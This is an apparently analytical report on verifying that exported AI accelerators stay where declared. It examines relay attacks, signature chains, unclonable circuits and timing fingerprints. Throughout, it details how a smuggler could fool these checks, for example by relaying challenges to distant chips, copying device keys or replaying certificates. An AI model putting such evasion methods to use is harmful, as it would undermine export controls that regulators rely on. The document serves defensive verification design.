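Parno raised this problem for attestation in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that signs statements about the computer's software. Parno pointed out that malware on a PC could forward the user's nonce to a TPM in a machine the attacker owns and return that machine's clean report. He called this a cuckoo attack. The report is convincing because the manufacturer's certificate shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, and the user has no independent way to learn which TPM is in the computer she is using.

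Parno considered distance bounding but rejected it because the TPMs of the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times, and their signing times varied considerably. Cutting the computer's network connection would not be enough either, because an attacker could extract the key from his own TPM and install it alongside the malware.

Parno suggested giving users a dedicated socket that connects directly to the TPM, or having the manufacturer print a code for its key on the case. Both work only if someone trustworthy has access to the real machine. An export-control agency rarely has such access, and the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly knew how to remove labels.

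Parno's attack uses a distant machine to produce the signature, while the smuggler uses one to do the computation. A verifier can therefore stop Parno's attack, but not the smuggler's, by knowing which key to expect and timing its signature.

*Catching the Cuckoo* (2017) returns to timing, this time to detect relays at a public kiosk that the user checks with a smart card. A training phase records how long the genuine exchange takes over many trials, including the noise from network collisions, processor scheduling and the TPM's workload. A relay adds steps, which may show up as extra delay. For an exported accelerator, an inspector could similarly record a series of timings at installation. To be detectable, a relay's extra delay would have to exceed the normal variation in a much longer computation.

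### VIPER's rule

Pioneer, the self-checking code for PCs, required that the machine have no contact with others during the test. *VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011) instead tried to make outside help too slow. It lets a computer's main processor check the software inside attached devices, such as the network card. Malware on a network card can send the challenge straight to a faster computer.

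Their rule assumes that the helper computes instantly. If $t_{\text{trip}}$ is the shortest possible round trip to a helper and $t_{\text{compute}}$ is the honest device's computing time, the relay is late only if

$$t_{\text{trip}} - t_{\text{compute}} > 0.$$

The honest device therefore has to finish before a message could travel to the helper and back. On an old gigabit network card, three blocks of the checksum took 827 nanoseconds. Putting two Ethernet messages of the smallest usable size on the wire takes 1,152 nanoseconds, which left a margin of 325 nanoseconds, while honest answers varied by about 4 nanoseconds. Li and colleagues built a relay to a second computer on a direct cable, and it took 43.72 microseconds.

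A task of 827 nanoseconds can't cover much memory, so VIPER runs hundreds of rounds. VIPER also makes the relay carry more data. The checksum has 26 running values, and the verifier's next nonce determines which one the card must return, so a distant accelerator has to send back all the values that might be needed.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that, to run the rounds without pauses, they had to double the work in each one, which made the computation take longer than the theoretical 1,152-nanosecond trip. They considered this a minor limitation because helpers on the internet are much further away. They also assumed that attackers cannot change the hardware, but a smuggler can install any network. On a 400-gigabit link, the same two messages take 3 nanoseconds to send.

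### How much distance a long challenge hides

A round trip through fibre takes one millisecond per 100 kilometres, so any time the verifier cannot account for is room for distance. If $T$ is the time limit and $t_{\text{helper}}$ is how long the distant accelerator computes, it can be as far away as

$$d = \frac{v\,(T - t_{\text{helper}})}{2},$$

where $v$ is the signal speed. Consider a challenge that takes 2.9 seconds, about as long as one test for recognising an individual chip. If genuine times vary by 1% for reasons the verifier can't identify, the limit has to allow another 29 milliseconds. An equally fast accelerator 2,900 kilometres away could then pass, which puts Shenzhen within reach of Kuala Lumpur.

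The table shows the same calculation for other challenges. The last column applies VIPER's assumption that the helper computes instantly.

| Challenge | Computing time | 1% variation | Reach, equally fast helper | Reach, instant helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short multiplication | 1 ms | 0.01 ms | 1 km | 100 km |
| Multiplication at $N = 32{,}768$ | 71 ms | 0.7 ms | 70 km | 7,100 km |
| SAGE's checksum | 0.5 s | 5 ms | 500 km | Anywhere on Earth |
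| Run to recognise one chip | 2.9 s | 29 ms | 2,900 km | Anywhere on Earth |
| Long test | 20 s | 200 ms | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth |

Longer challenges make slower hardware easier to detect, but they are poor tests of location. Relaying a challenge to a distant accelerator adds the travel delay only once, while the allowance for timing variation grows with the length of the task.

The 1% figure also favours the verifier. With the 150-millisecond limit, an H100 that needs 71 milliseconds could pass from 7,900 kilometres away, and a B200 that needs 31 milliseconds could pass from 11,900 kilometres away. Even if the limit were exactly the H100's 71 milliseconds, a B200 could pass from 4,000 kilometres away.

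The time limit must also allow for network delay. IAPS cites a delay of 4.665 milliseconds each way between Tokyo and Osaka, or 9.3 milliseconds for the round trip. The cities are about 400 kilometres apart, so a round trip over straight fibre would take about 4 milliseconds. If a verifier in Osaka accepts 9.3 milliseconds as normal, a smuggler with a more direct line gains about 5 milliseconds, enough to put the accelerator about 500 kilometres farther away.

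Such lines are easy to rent. IAPS estimates that a single unused fibre costs roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. A line from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen would therefore cost about $155,000 to $2.3 million a month, which is too much to pay to hide one chip. But a nonce and a hash are only a few dozen bytes each, so one line could serve thousands of decoys, and IAPS notes that many likely adversaries already have access to private fibre.

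### A quick exchange before a heavy one

If a verifier measures distance with a signed ping and then tests capacity with a long challenge, the decoy can answer the ping itself and relay the challenge to a distant accelerator.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, combine evidence in this way for rented GPUs. They timed connections to a server with a B200 from internet probes around the world, and 168 of the probes placed it within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. In another measurement, without nearby landmarks, the delays could not rule out that a machine supposedly in Sofia was in Reykjavik. They also recorded the chip's pattern of memory delays, at about 2.5 seconds per snapshot, and hashed everything into one certificate.

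Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a relay can defeat the network timing, but they argue that a stand-in would still fail because it cannot reproduce the memory pattern. However, the stand-in can answer the probes locally and fetch the pattern from the registered chip, wherever that is. A hash shows only that someone put both pieces of evidence in the same file, and the pattern takes so long to measure that the extra delay from fetching it would not be noticeable.

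The heavy task could also come first, followed by rapid questions about its result. A matrix product is unsuitable for this because the decoy can calculate any single entry with 32,768 multiplications, which takes an ordinary processor microseconds. The result would have to be large, and slow for the decoy to rebuild, like the contents of a proof of space. The distant accelerator would then have to send all of it to the decoy before the questions began, but it could start sending while still computing. The transfer would therefore cause a delay only if the accelerator produced data faster than the link could carry them.

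### Many rounds with the verifier in between

The verifier can also split a heavy task into short rounds and release each nonce only after it receives the previous answer. A relay then has to send messages to the distant accelerator and back in every round. If the accelerator instead derived each round from the one before, the distant chip could run the whole chain with only one round trip.

At its rated speed, an H100 can multiply two matrices with $N = 7{,}900$ in a millisecond. A hundred such rounds contain about 40% more arithmetic than the single multiplication at $N = 32{,}768$. If the round trip between the chip and a landmark near Kuala Lumpur takes 3 milliseconds, a genuine H100 finishes the hundred rounds in 0.4 seconds and is idle for three-quarters of that time. A relay to Shenzhen adds 2.5 seconds over the hundred rounds. The verifier can ignore rounds that congestion slowed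 down, because the relay is late in every round.

The time limit for one round might be 6 milliseconds, which allows for slow H100s. A signal can travel at most 900 kilometres and back in that time, even in a vacuum, so no accelerator in China could respond within the limit, however fast it was.

However, the short round is a weaker test of capacity. An RTX 5090 would take 4.7 milliseconds for the same multiplication, and with a quick connection to the landmark it would meet the 6-millisecond limit. A smuggler could therefore pass both kinds of test by leaving one such card at the site for the short rounds and relaying longer tests to Shenzhen.

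Malaysia is far enough from China to allow a heavier round. At $N = 12{,}288$, the multiplication takes a typical H100 about 3.8 milliseconds and a very slow one about 7.3. With the same 3-millisecond connection, both would pass a limit of 12 milliseconds. In that time a signal in a vacuum could travel at most 1,800 kilometres and back, which is just short of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory. One RTX 5090 would need 18 milliseconds and fail, although two sharing the work would pass. These times are calculated, and starting the job and hashing the product would lengthen them. Nearer the border, the verifier has to use lighter rounds, which cheaper hardware can answer.

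Memory tests also fit into short rounds. Once the 60 gigabytes of challenge data are in place, each nonce can select a different 3 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in about a millisecond. The prover has to keep all 60 gigabytes ready because it can't predict which part comes next. Some tests can't be split into short rounds, such as one that measures how fast a chip runs once it is hot.

Ideally, the device key would sign every round.

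### Data that the relay has to carry

The remaining remedy is to make the message itself heavy. If the verifier sends 60 gigabytes of random data and times a computation on all of it, the decoy has to forward the data before the distant accelerator can finish. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second, that takes

$$\frac{60 \times 8\ \text{Gbit}}{100\ \text{Gbit/s}} = 4.8\ \text{s},$$

whatever the distance. As in the memory tests, the data must be incompressible.

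The 4.8 seconds count against the relay only if the data reach the decoy faster than the decoy can forward them. Li and colleagues, who suggested this method for VIPER but left it to future work, require the verifier's link to the device to be faster than the device's link to the helper. A verifier sending the 60 gigabytes over a one-gigabit internet connection needs eight minutes, and the decoy can forward each packet as it arrives, so the relay finishes only a few tens of milliseconds late.

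The method therefore suits a verifier with its own equipment at the site. The data would arrive in 1.2 seconds through a 400-gigabit port, and relaying it over a 100-gigabit line would take about 3.6 seconds longer. A smuggler could eliminate that delay by renting four such lines, but he would be paying for far more long-distance capacity than a few dozen bytes need. If one test covered a thousand accelerators at once, he would need a thousand times as much capacity.

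### An accelerator across the street

None of these remedies excludes a helper in the same building or city. A machine 100 metres away adds one microsecond to the round trip, and even one across the city adds less than the temperature-related variation in a single H100's time on the longer tests. The bulk-data method also fails, because links inside a data centre can be as fast as the verifier's own. This limitation is inherent in distance bounding, which, according to Avoine and colleagues, can show that a device is inside the permitted zone but not whether someone else in that zone is relaying its messages.

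Passing the challenge to a helper accelerator often does not matter to a regulator who only wants to know whether the computing power has left the country. If the helper has to be within a few hundred kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, a capable accelerator is still in the region, though that region also includes Singapore and part of Sumatra.

A chip that has moved from an approved company to a barred one across the street would still answer in time. This matters if the rules restrict who may use a chip, and IAPS mentions barred organisations as well as barred countries.

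The hardest cases are near borders. IAPS notes that Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, and estimates that a private fibre between them would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The whole exchange, including the computation, would have to take less than a millisecond to exclude a fast helper in Kaliningrad. A slow H100 could do only a very small multiplication in that time, and the clock would have to be almost next to it. A regulator would probably do better to send an inspector in such places.

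## Tying the device key to the computation

A relay works because the signature and the arithmetic can come from different machines. To stop it, a designer has to make the arithmetic depend on the key. The chip can sign the finished answer with the key, use the key in every step, or hold the key inside the circuits that move the data. In the strongest designs, the chip's own physical irregularities replace the key.

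### A signature on the finished answer

In the weakest design, the device signs the root hash of the matrix product, as the decoy in Kuala Lumpur did with the hash from Shenzhen. The signature shows that someone who could use the key had the hash, but not that the signer computed it.

Operators could do this on current GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the GPU's attestation report is a measurement response in the format of SPDM 1.1, an industry standard that devices use to identify themselves. A request in that format has a field for a 32-byte nonce, which the prover can fill with a hash of the verifier's nonce and the answer. But the host software chooses those 32 bytes, and the signing step doesn't check whether the chip's own matrix units computed the answer.

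Adding a second signature from the host processor does little to tie the device key to the computation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of rented machines that embeds the GPU's report in a signed report from the Intel processor and renews both about every 72 minutes. The paper calls this a single cryptographic proof, but it ties the GPU to the processor only if the protected software on the processor fetched the report from a GPU in the same machine, and neither report shows that the GPU did any arithmetic.

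### A signature in every round

A signature binds much more tightly if the computation can't continue without it. Let $x_0$ be the verifier's nonce, $k$ the device key and $H$ a hash function. Let $f$ expand a seed into two matrices, multiply them and return the root hash of the product. Round $i$ is then

$$y_i = f(x_{i-1}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{Sign}_k(y_i), \qquad x_i = H(y_i, s_i).$$

The matrices for each round come from the device key's signature on the previous round, so nobody can start a round before the key has signed the one before it.

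Suppose the key stays in a chip in Kuala Lumpur and a remote accelerator does the multiplying, with a round-trip delay of 20 milliseconds. Each round needs one trip, so 1,000 rounds add 20 seconds. An H100 multiplies matrices with $N = 12{,}288$ in about 3.8 milliseconds. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured 4.4 milliseconds for a signed report from an AMD server processor. If signing took that long here, a genuine chip would finish all 1,000 rounds in 8.2 seconds and the relay in 28.2. Even if the remote accelerator multiplied instantly, the relay would need 24.4 seconds.

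As with any relayed challenge, the spare time in each round limits how far the helper can be from the key, but here signing also uses up part of the time limit. A limit of 12 milliseconds is just long enough for a very slow H100. With that limit, an ordinary H100 could be up to 380 kilometres away by fibre, and a helper that computed instantly could be up to 760 kilometres away. Running more rounds doesn't shorten these distances, but it makes the total delay far larger than any internet delay, so the verifier can time the whole chain from another continent. It could not do this if it released each nonce itself.

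The chain measures the distance between the accelerator and the key, so the verifier still needs a timed, signed ping to show that the key is near Kuala Lumpur.

Checking this is harder than checking a single multiplication because nobody can predict the signatures without the key, so the verifier can't prepare the answers on a reference chip. Instead, the prover sends one hash of all 1,000 roots and signatures before the deadline and the list itself afterwards. The verifier checks the signatures, picks some rounds at random, and tests rows of their products as before. The hash has to cover the whole list, or a cheating prover could compute just the last few rounds in time and fill in the others later, with only one false step where the two parts join.

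### How quickly a GPU can sign

Most published timings cover the whole attestation procedure, so they give only an upper limit on the GPU's signing time. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs for an H200 and a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, including the processor's report and the verification. *PAL\*M* (2026) reports 1.11 and 0.96 seconds in two experiments with an H100, with NVIDIA's remote service verifying the GPU. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), attesting an H100 and an AMD virtual machine took 8.3 seconds.

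| Evidence | Time per report | Time for 1,000 reports | 20-second relay delay, as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD processor's report alone (*2cVM*) | 4.4 ms | 4.4 s | About 450% |
| H100, whole procedure (*PAL\*M*) | 0.96–1.11 s | 16–19 min | About 2% |
| H200, whole procedure (*EnclaveX*) | 1.16 s | 19 min | 1.7% |
| H100, whole procedure (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*) | 8.3 s | 2.3 h | 0.2% |

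Each round takes a second or more, and the relay adds very little to that. Software that the operator controls probably takes up much of each round, and a smuggler who rewrote it to save 20 milliseconds a round would hide the relay completely. Random variation is a smaller problem. The standard deviation in *EnclaveX* was 0.03 seconds, which would come to only about one second over 1,000 independent rounds.

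The verifier should ask only for the GPU's own report in each round and do all the checking after the deadline. Anyone with an H100 could measure how long the GPU takes to produce the report. NVIDIA has had little reason to speed this up, since it describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup.

The GPU's main computing units could sign far faster. *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022) cites a GPU program that produces 8.71 million signatures a second. But the program reaches that rate by working on many signatures at once, and the signatures in a chain must be made one after another. The key would also have to be held in the computing units, where the operator's own programs run.

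It might be better to replace most of the signatures with message authentication codes, a kind of keyed hash that takes far less work to compute. The security processor could draw a random key, sign a hash of it once, and use the key to compute a code in each round. It would publish the random key after the deadline so that the verifier could check every code. According to Gu and colleagues, one of the H100's security processors already checks such codes on commands from the host. With codes instead of signatures, rounds could be much shorter. At $N = 4{,}096$ the multiplication takes about 0.14 milliseconds, and a limit of 0.3 milliseconds per round would exclude any helper more than 30 kilometres away by fibre. This estimate omits the time to pass each result to the security processor, which might well exceed the multiplication time.

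### A key in the path of the data

A chip with dead matrix units could sign results computed by a working accelerator in the next rack. Even very short rounds would not rule this out, because the relay adds only microseconds. To prevent it, the key would have to act on data too large to leave the package in time.

A cipher circuit between the processor and the high-bandwidth memory could mix a device secret into every block a test program reads. The genuine H100 could read 60 gigabytes through this circuit in 18 milliseconds. A neighbouring accelerator would have to get the same mixed data from the first chip over PCIe, which takes about 940 milliseconds. Mixing the secret into the numbers that enter the matrix units would have a similar effect.

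The secret must never be visible to software. If a program on the GPU could read it, the operator could send it in one short message to a distant accelerator, which would compute the same function. The H100's existing encryption hardware has this problem. An article in ACM Queue describes an engine that encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU, but the driver on the host negotiates the keys and so knows them. An operator who runs his own driver could send those keys to another machine.

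Newer chips come closer to tying the key to the computation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100 leaves its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted and that its successor, the B100, encrypts it, though the researchers couldn't test a B100. This suggests that a manufacturer can encrypt data on its way to and from memory. But memory encryption is meant to be invisible to programs. They read back what they wrote whatever the key is, so the key doesn't affect the answer to a challenge.

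This keyed circuit would need a new way to check answers, because only someone with the secret can compute the correct answer. The manufacturer could keep a copy of every chip's secret, but its database would then be an obvious target. A one-time key that the chip publishes after the deadline would avoid this.

### Running the test inside a protected machine

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode offers a partial substitute on existing chips. In this mode the GPU works with a protected virtual machine that the server's operator can't look into. At startup, the GPU and the driver inside that machine agree on a secret, and they use keys derived from it to protect the commands and data they exchange. If the verifier's own program ran in that machine, the program could send the GPU a multiplication and receive the product over a connection that ends inside the chip. The operator couldn't insert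 another accelerator into that connection without the keys.

The protected machine is the weak point. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of it also undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite a dozen papers on flaws in the AMD and Intel versions. They also couldn't determine how well the system protects the path that ordinary computing jobs take, because NVIDIA has not published the code for that path.

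Operators may also object to the slowdown. *EnclaveX* measured overheads of 35% to 63% in text-generation speed on an H200, with smaller losses when the GPU handled more requests together. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* found a difference of less than 3% on an H100, but with only one request arriving per second. An operator could turn the mode on only for tests, though each change requires a GPU reset.

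### Whether the key can leave the chip

All of these designs assume that the key stays in its chip. If it does, a timely signed ping shows that the chip is near the landmark. If the smuggler has moved the chip to Shenzhen, the ping arrives late. If he has left a broken chip in Kuala Lumpur and relays the arithmetic to a working one in Shenzhen, each round of the chain arrives late. He can still pass by using a working accelerator near the broken chip, but then there is a capable accelerator in the area.

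Now suppose he has copied the key. The decoy in Kuala Lumpur holds one copy and answers the ping. For the chain, the decoy forwards the nonce to Shenzhen, where the diverted accelerator has another copy beside it and can run all 1,000 rounds without further messages. This cuts the delay from 20 seconds to one extra round trip of about 25 milliseconds. He could also put a copy beside a few gaming cards in Kuala Lumpur.

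No change to the protocol can stop an impostor who has the device key and enough computing power from producing the right answer, because the genuine chip computes that answer from only the nonce, the key and public information. A keyed memory circuit would slow the impostor only if his hardware lacked a fast enough cipher. A one-time key from the security processor doesn't help either, because it is certified with the device key, which the impostor can use to certify his own.

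Much therefore depends on how hard it is to copy the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that someone with physical access and specialised laboratory equipment could extract the keys. If such an attack usually ruins the chip, as Gu and colleagues expect, it makes little sense for a smuggler, who needs the key and a working accelerator from the same chip. But a flaw in the security firmware, or a leak from the manufacturer, could expose keys without damaging the chip.

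If regulators suspect copying, they can ask for the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose random requests to send specific chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that the burden would be small, citing a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year anyway. They expect some owners to submit replicas with the right serial numbers. Staff who powered up the chip on their own equipment could have it produce both a signature and a matrix product without going through the operator.

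### Circuits that nobody can copy

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that removes the need for a stored secret. Its output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, such as which of two supposedly identical paths carries a signal faster. Even the manufacturer can't make a second chip with the same differences. An attacker who has studied the chip may still be able to build a software model that predicts the circuit's output, but a time limit defeats this attack if the model is slower than the circuit.

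In *Time-Bounded Authentication of FPGAs* (2011), Mehrdad Majzoobi and Farinaz Koushanfar applied this idea to FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange. The chip sets up a circuit that measures delays in its own logic, and the results identify the chip. An impostor would have to work out the circuit from its configuration file and simulate it with the genuine chip's delays, and the deadline is meant to be too short for that. Majzoobi and Koushanfar tested the method on Xilinx Virtex-5 chips, correcting for changes in temperature and voltage.

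Ulrich Rührmair introduced SIMPL systems, short for "simulation possible, but laborious", in 2009. The maker publishes a complete description of the device, so there is no secret to steal. Anyone can use the description to calculate the device's answers slowly, but only the device can give them quickly. The verifier sends a random input, times the reply, and then checks it by running the slow simulation. Rührmair and his colleagues proposed building such devices from special memory cells or arrays of analogue circuits, and studied these designs largely through simulation.

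PUFatt, which Koushanfar, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and three colleagues published in 2014, comes closest to what an accelerator test needs. It adds a physically unclonable function (PUF) to the kind of timed checksum that SWATT introduced. Two arithmetic units in the same processor work on the same inputs, and which one finishes each bit first depends on the particular chip. The checksum uses these results as it runs, so a faster computer that took over the work would have to keep fetching them from the genuine device. The verifier can calculate the right answer from a model of the chip's delays. The team built a prototype on an FPGA to show that the method was practical.

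PUFatt has the same structure as the chain of signatures, but uses a physical race instead of a key. An accelerator built this way would avoid the problem of copied keys, but it would have to correct errors in the PUF outputs before using them. The outputs vary slightly from run to run, and one wrong bit would change every later round. Someone would also have to measure each chip before it was sold.

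The speed gap is the most doubtful part. A smuggler could run his model on an accelerator that does a thousand trillion operations a second, so a time limit too short for a desktop computer may not stop him. This is especially serious for SIMPL systems, because he doesn't have to build the model.

Tee and Happel propose using the natural variation in existing GPUs in the same way, with a software fingerprint instead of a key. They say the method is secure only if nobody can simulate the chip within the expected response time. They consider this condition hard to meet and have not shown that their function meets it.

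### What each design needs

| Design | What has to change | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the answer | Nothing in the chip | Anyone whose test program the operator agrees to run |
| Signature in every round, through existing attestation requests | Nothing in the chip, but rounds may be slow | The same |
| Test inside a protected virtual machine | A processor and GPU that support confidential computing | Anyone whose virtual machine the operator agrees to host |
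| Fast authentication code in every round | Security firmware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Keyed circuit in the memory or matrix path | New silicon | The manufacturer, in future chips |
| Purpose-built PUF with a time limit | New silicon, and a measurement of each chip | The manufacturer, in future chips |
| Software fingerprint | Nothing in the chip, but someone has to measure it first | Anyone with early access to the chip |

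Regulators can't write the firmware, because the GPU's security processors run only code that NVIDIA has signed. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that some hardware-based checks may need only firmware or driver updates that build on existing security features. Avellar and Grunewald expect that manufacturers could add delay-based location checks through a firmware update within about a year. Adding fast per-round codes seems like a similar job, if the existing security processors can exchange data with the computing units quickly enough.

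New silicon would take longer and would not help with accelerators that have already shipped. It would also need tamper protection, which O'Gara and colleagues list among the challenges that still require research.

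## Recognising a chip by its timing behaviour

Existing accelerators differ in small ways that ordinary software can measure. Chips of different designs connect their processors to memory differently, and manufacturing leaves some circuits slightly slower than others. A verifier could use these differences as a fingerprint, without needing new silicon or relying on the device key.

Recognising a device class means telling an H100 from a B200 or a gaming card. This would catch a faster chip that delays its response to pass for a slower one, which a time limit cannot do. Recognising an individual chip means telling one H100 from another, which would also expose a smuggler who sold the registered chip and replaced it with another H100. This is much harder, because all H100s share one design and differ only by small manufacturing variations.

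### Clock skew

*Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and Claffy, 2005) showed how to recognise a computer from thousands of kilometres away by its clock. Every computer's clock runs slightly fast or slow. The rate of error is called its skew and is usually given in parts per million (ppm). A skew of 10 ppm is about 0.9 seconds a day.

Most operating systems can put a timestamp in the packets they send, so the measurer only has to collect ordinary traffic. Suppose packet $i$ arrives $x_i$ seconds after the first one by the measurer's clock, and the sender's timestamps put the gap at $w_i$ seconds. The difference

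$$y_i = w_i - x_i$$

drifts steadily upwards if the sender's clock is fast and downwards if it is slow, and the slope of the drift is the skew. Network delay makes packets arrive late, which pushes points down. The method therefore fits the line that lies just above all the points, so that the least delayed packets determine the slope.

Kohno and colleagues followed 69 apparently identical PCs in a university computer room for 38 days. The PCs' clock skews ranged from about −6 to 49 ppm. Estimates for a single machine on different days differed by at most 0.7 ppm on average, though one machine's varied by more than 5 ppm. Estimates for a laptop were within 0.67 ppm of each other when it was used in homes, offices and a public library on both American coasts.

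This precision separates some machines but not all. The team estimated from two hours of internet traffic that a passive observer learns at least six bits about a machine, enough to sort machines into about 64 groups. The 100,000 GPUs in NVIDIA's monitoring service would fall into groups of roughly 1,600. *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (2020) also reports that most skews lie close to zero, so the method can't identify devices uniquely in large populations. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* concludes that the spread of skews in a real network makes precise identification hard or even impossible.

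Skew is also easy to hide or copy. Kohno and colleagues suggest that an operating system could hide its skew by multiplying its timestamps by a random factor chosen at start-up. They had detected 200 simulated computers on one machine partly because the timestamp clocks all had nearly the same skew. The simulator's author responded by giving each simulated computer a random skew. *On the Reliability of Wireless Fingerprinting using Clock Skews* (Arackaparambil, Bratus and colleagues, 2010) demonstrates a similar forgery for wireless access points and presents better measurements to counter it.

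The timestamps come from the host computer's clock, so swapping the GPU would leave the clock skew unchanged. A decoy that knows the registered skew can reproduce it with one multiplication, because the skew is a single number that doesn't depend on the verifier's challenge.

### Telling models apart by their memory

Alpay and Alpay, who timed a rented B200 with internet probes as described earlier, also inferred a chip's model from its memory delays. Their program has one multiprocessor at a time read from 64 locations spread across the high-bandwidth memory. It bypasses the caches and makes each read depend on the one before, so the chip can't overlap them. This produces a table of delays for every pairing of multiprocessor and location. They then use a standard method for splitting a network in two to look for two groups of multiprocessors with opposite patterns, where the memory near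 one group is far from the other.

| Chip | Multiprocessors | Groups found | Correlation between the groups' delays | Extra delay across the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | None | 0.00 | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

The V100 has one undivided memory system, the H200 has a cache split into two halves, and the B200 has two pieces of silicon in one package. On the B200, a read that crosses from one piece to the other takes 308 cycles instead of 278. This 30-cycle delay is more than 300 times the random variation that Alpay and Alpay measured on another chip, so it is very easy to detect.

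The split alone probably can't distinguish an H100 from an H200, since Zhixian Jin and colleagues had earlier found a similar step in the A100 and H100. If the verifier checked only the group sizes and the extra delay, a B200 could also look much like an H200 by leaving eight multiprocessors idle in each half.

### Rounding errors as a class mark

Chip models also differ in how their arithmetic rounds. Monfared and colleagues use such a difference in their residency test. They attribute it to NVIDIA's software libraries choosing different routines on different chips, to the routines adding numbers in different orders, and to some routines rounding only once when they multiply and then add. The test runs a fixed series of neural-network layers several times with the inputs grouped differently. Each grouping triggers different routines, and the accumulated deviations identify the chip model.

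A verifier may be able to detect such differences from a very short answer. According to *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Schlögl and colleagues built "boundary samples", inputs that lie on the border between two of a model's categories. The model might label the same image a cat on one kind of hardware and a dog on another.

A nonce could set the input so that an impostor cannot reuse a mark he obtained earlier. He would then have to reproduce an H100's rounding on other hardware within the time limit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows how he might do this. Its method lets an auditor with one type of GPU repeat training done on another. Both GPUs compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each operation. They can still round differently when a result falls very near the boundary between two 32-bit numbers, so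 the trainer records which way its GPU rounded in those cases and the auditor copies the choice.

An impostor could use the same trick only if a genuine H100 supplied the rounding choices for each fresh input, and he could then relay the whole challenge to that H100 instead. He could also work out the order in which an H100 performs its operations and imitate it without an H100's help, but this would probably be slow on chips whose matrix units round differently. With a deadline, the rounding pattern is therefore somewhat useful for ruling out other chip models, but not for ruling out a distant H100.

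### Checking for a real GPU by rendering

Website operators face a simpler version of the problem when they try to tell whether a visitor is a person with an ordinary computer or an automated program. In *Rendering on Real Silicon*, Noever and McKee (2026) had browsers draw a fixed graphics scene and timed each frame. Programs that imitated a GPU in software averaged 26.3 milliseconds a frame, compared with 5.1 for genuine GPUs.

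Noever and McKee also compared automated and human sessions on real Intel graphics chips with the same browser engine. Timing varied 2.6 times as much from one frame to the next in the automated sessions. They suggest this is because a browser with no display lacks the regular screen refresh that steadies the timing. The comparison covers 34 sessions on one family of chips, and they make no claim about other families.

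The method classifies machines and deliberately avoids identifying individual ones. It would catch a decoy with no graphics hardware only if the decoy reported its true timings, since the browser measures the frame times and reports them. It also works poorly for data-centre accelerators, because an H100 devotes almost none of its circuitry to graphics. A timed matrix multiplication is a better test of chip type.

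### Latency maps and topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay's certificates also cover individual chips. For this, their program times reads from the chip's shared cache. The delay depends on how far each multiprocessor is from the part of the cache that holds the data. The resulting map of delays stayed stable while they kept an RTX 5090 fully busy for six hours, with 26.5 of its 32 gigabytes in use. Across 358 snapshots, the correlation with the first map never fell below 0.9997, and a multiprocessor's average delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles.

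Alpay and Alpay then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card of the same generation. After they removed differences in overall speed, a simple classifier used the delays to match all 358 multiprocessors to the right card. But the cards are different products, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so the result does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for that claim.

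*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compares two L40s, which are smaller data-centre GPUs. Their average L2 cache delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps of delay by multiprocessor had a correlation of only 0.63. The delay for a given multiprocessor typically differed by about 12 cycles between the cards, while repeated measurements on one card differed by less than 0.01. A classifier distinguished the two cards every time.

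Two cards are enough to show that chips of the same model can differ, but not how often two chips in a large population would look alike. That depends partly on why they differ. NVIDIA enables 142 of the L40's 144 multiprocessors, and Alpay and Başaran think the timing maps differ because of both manufacturing variation and which units are disabled. On the first card, the two halves of the map matched to within about one cycle on average, which suggests that position on the chip determines most of the delay and random variation adds little. If the disabled units explain most of the difference between cards, many L40s would have nearly the same map, because there are only 10,296 ways to choose two units from 144.

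### Replaying a certificate

The certificate joins several hashes,

$$C = H(\text{source}) \,\|\, H(\text{config}) \,\|\, H(S) \,\|\, H(R) \,\|\, M,$$

where $R$ is the raw measurements, $S$ a summary of them, and $M$ the device details and the rule for judging them. Anyone can check that the summary matches its hash and passes the rule, without a GPU.

No input to this formula comes from the verifier, so a host that controls the probe could save the measurements from a genuine chip, sell the chip, and build new certificates from the old data. Alpay and Alpay list replayed evidence as a threat and argue that another chip could not reproduce the registered map, but this defence fails if the host makes the probe return saved numbers. They describe the guarantee as "not tamper-proof" and say that the certificate works for cooperative hosts, so it does not cover smugglers.

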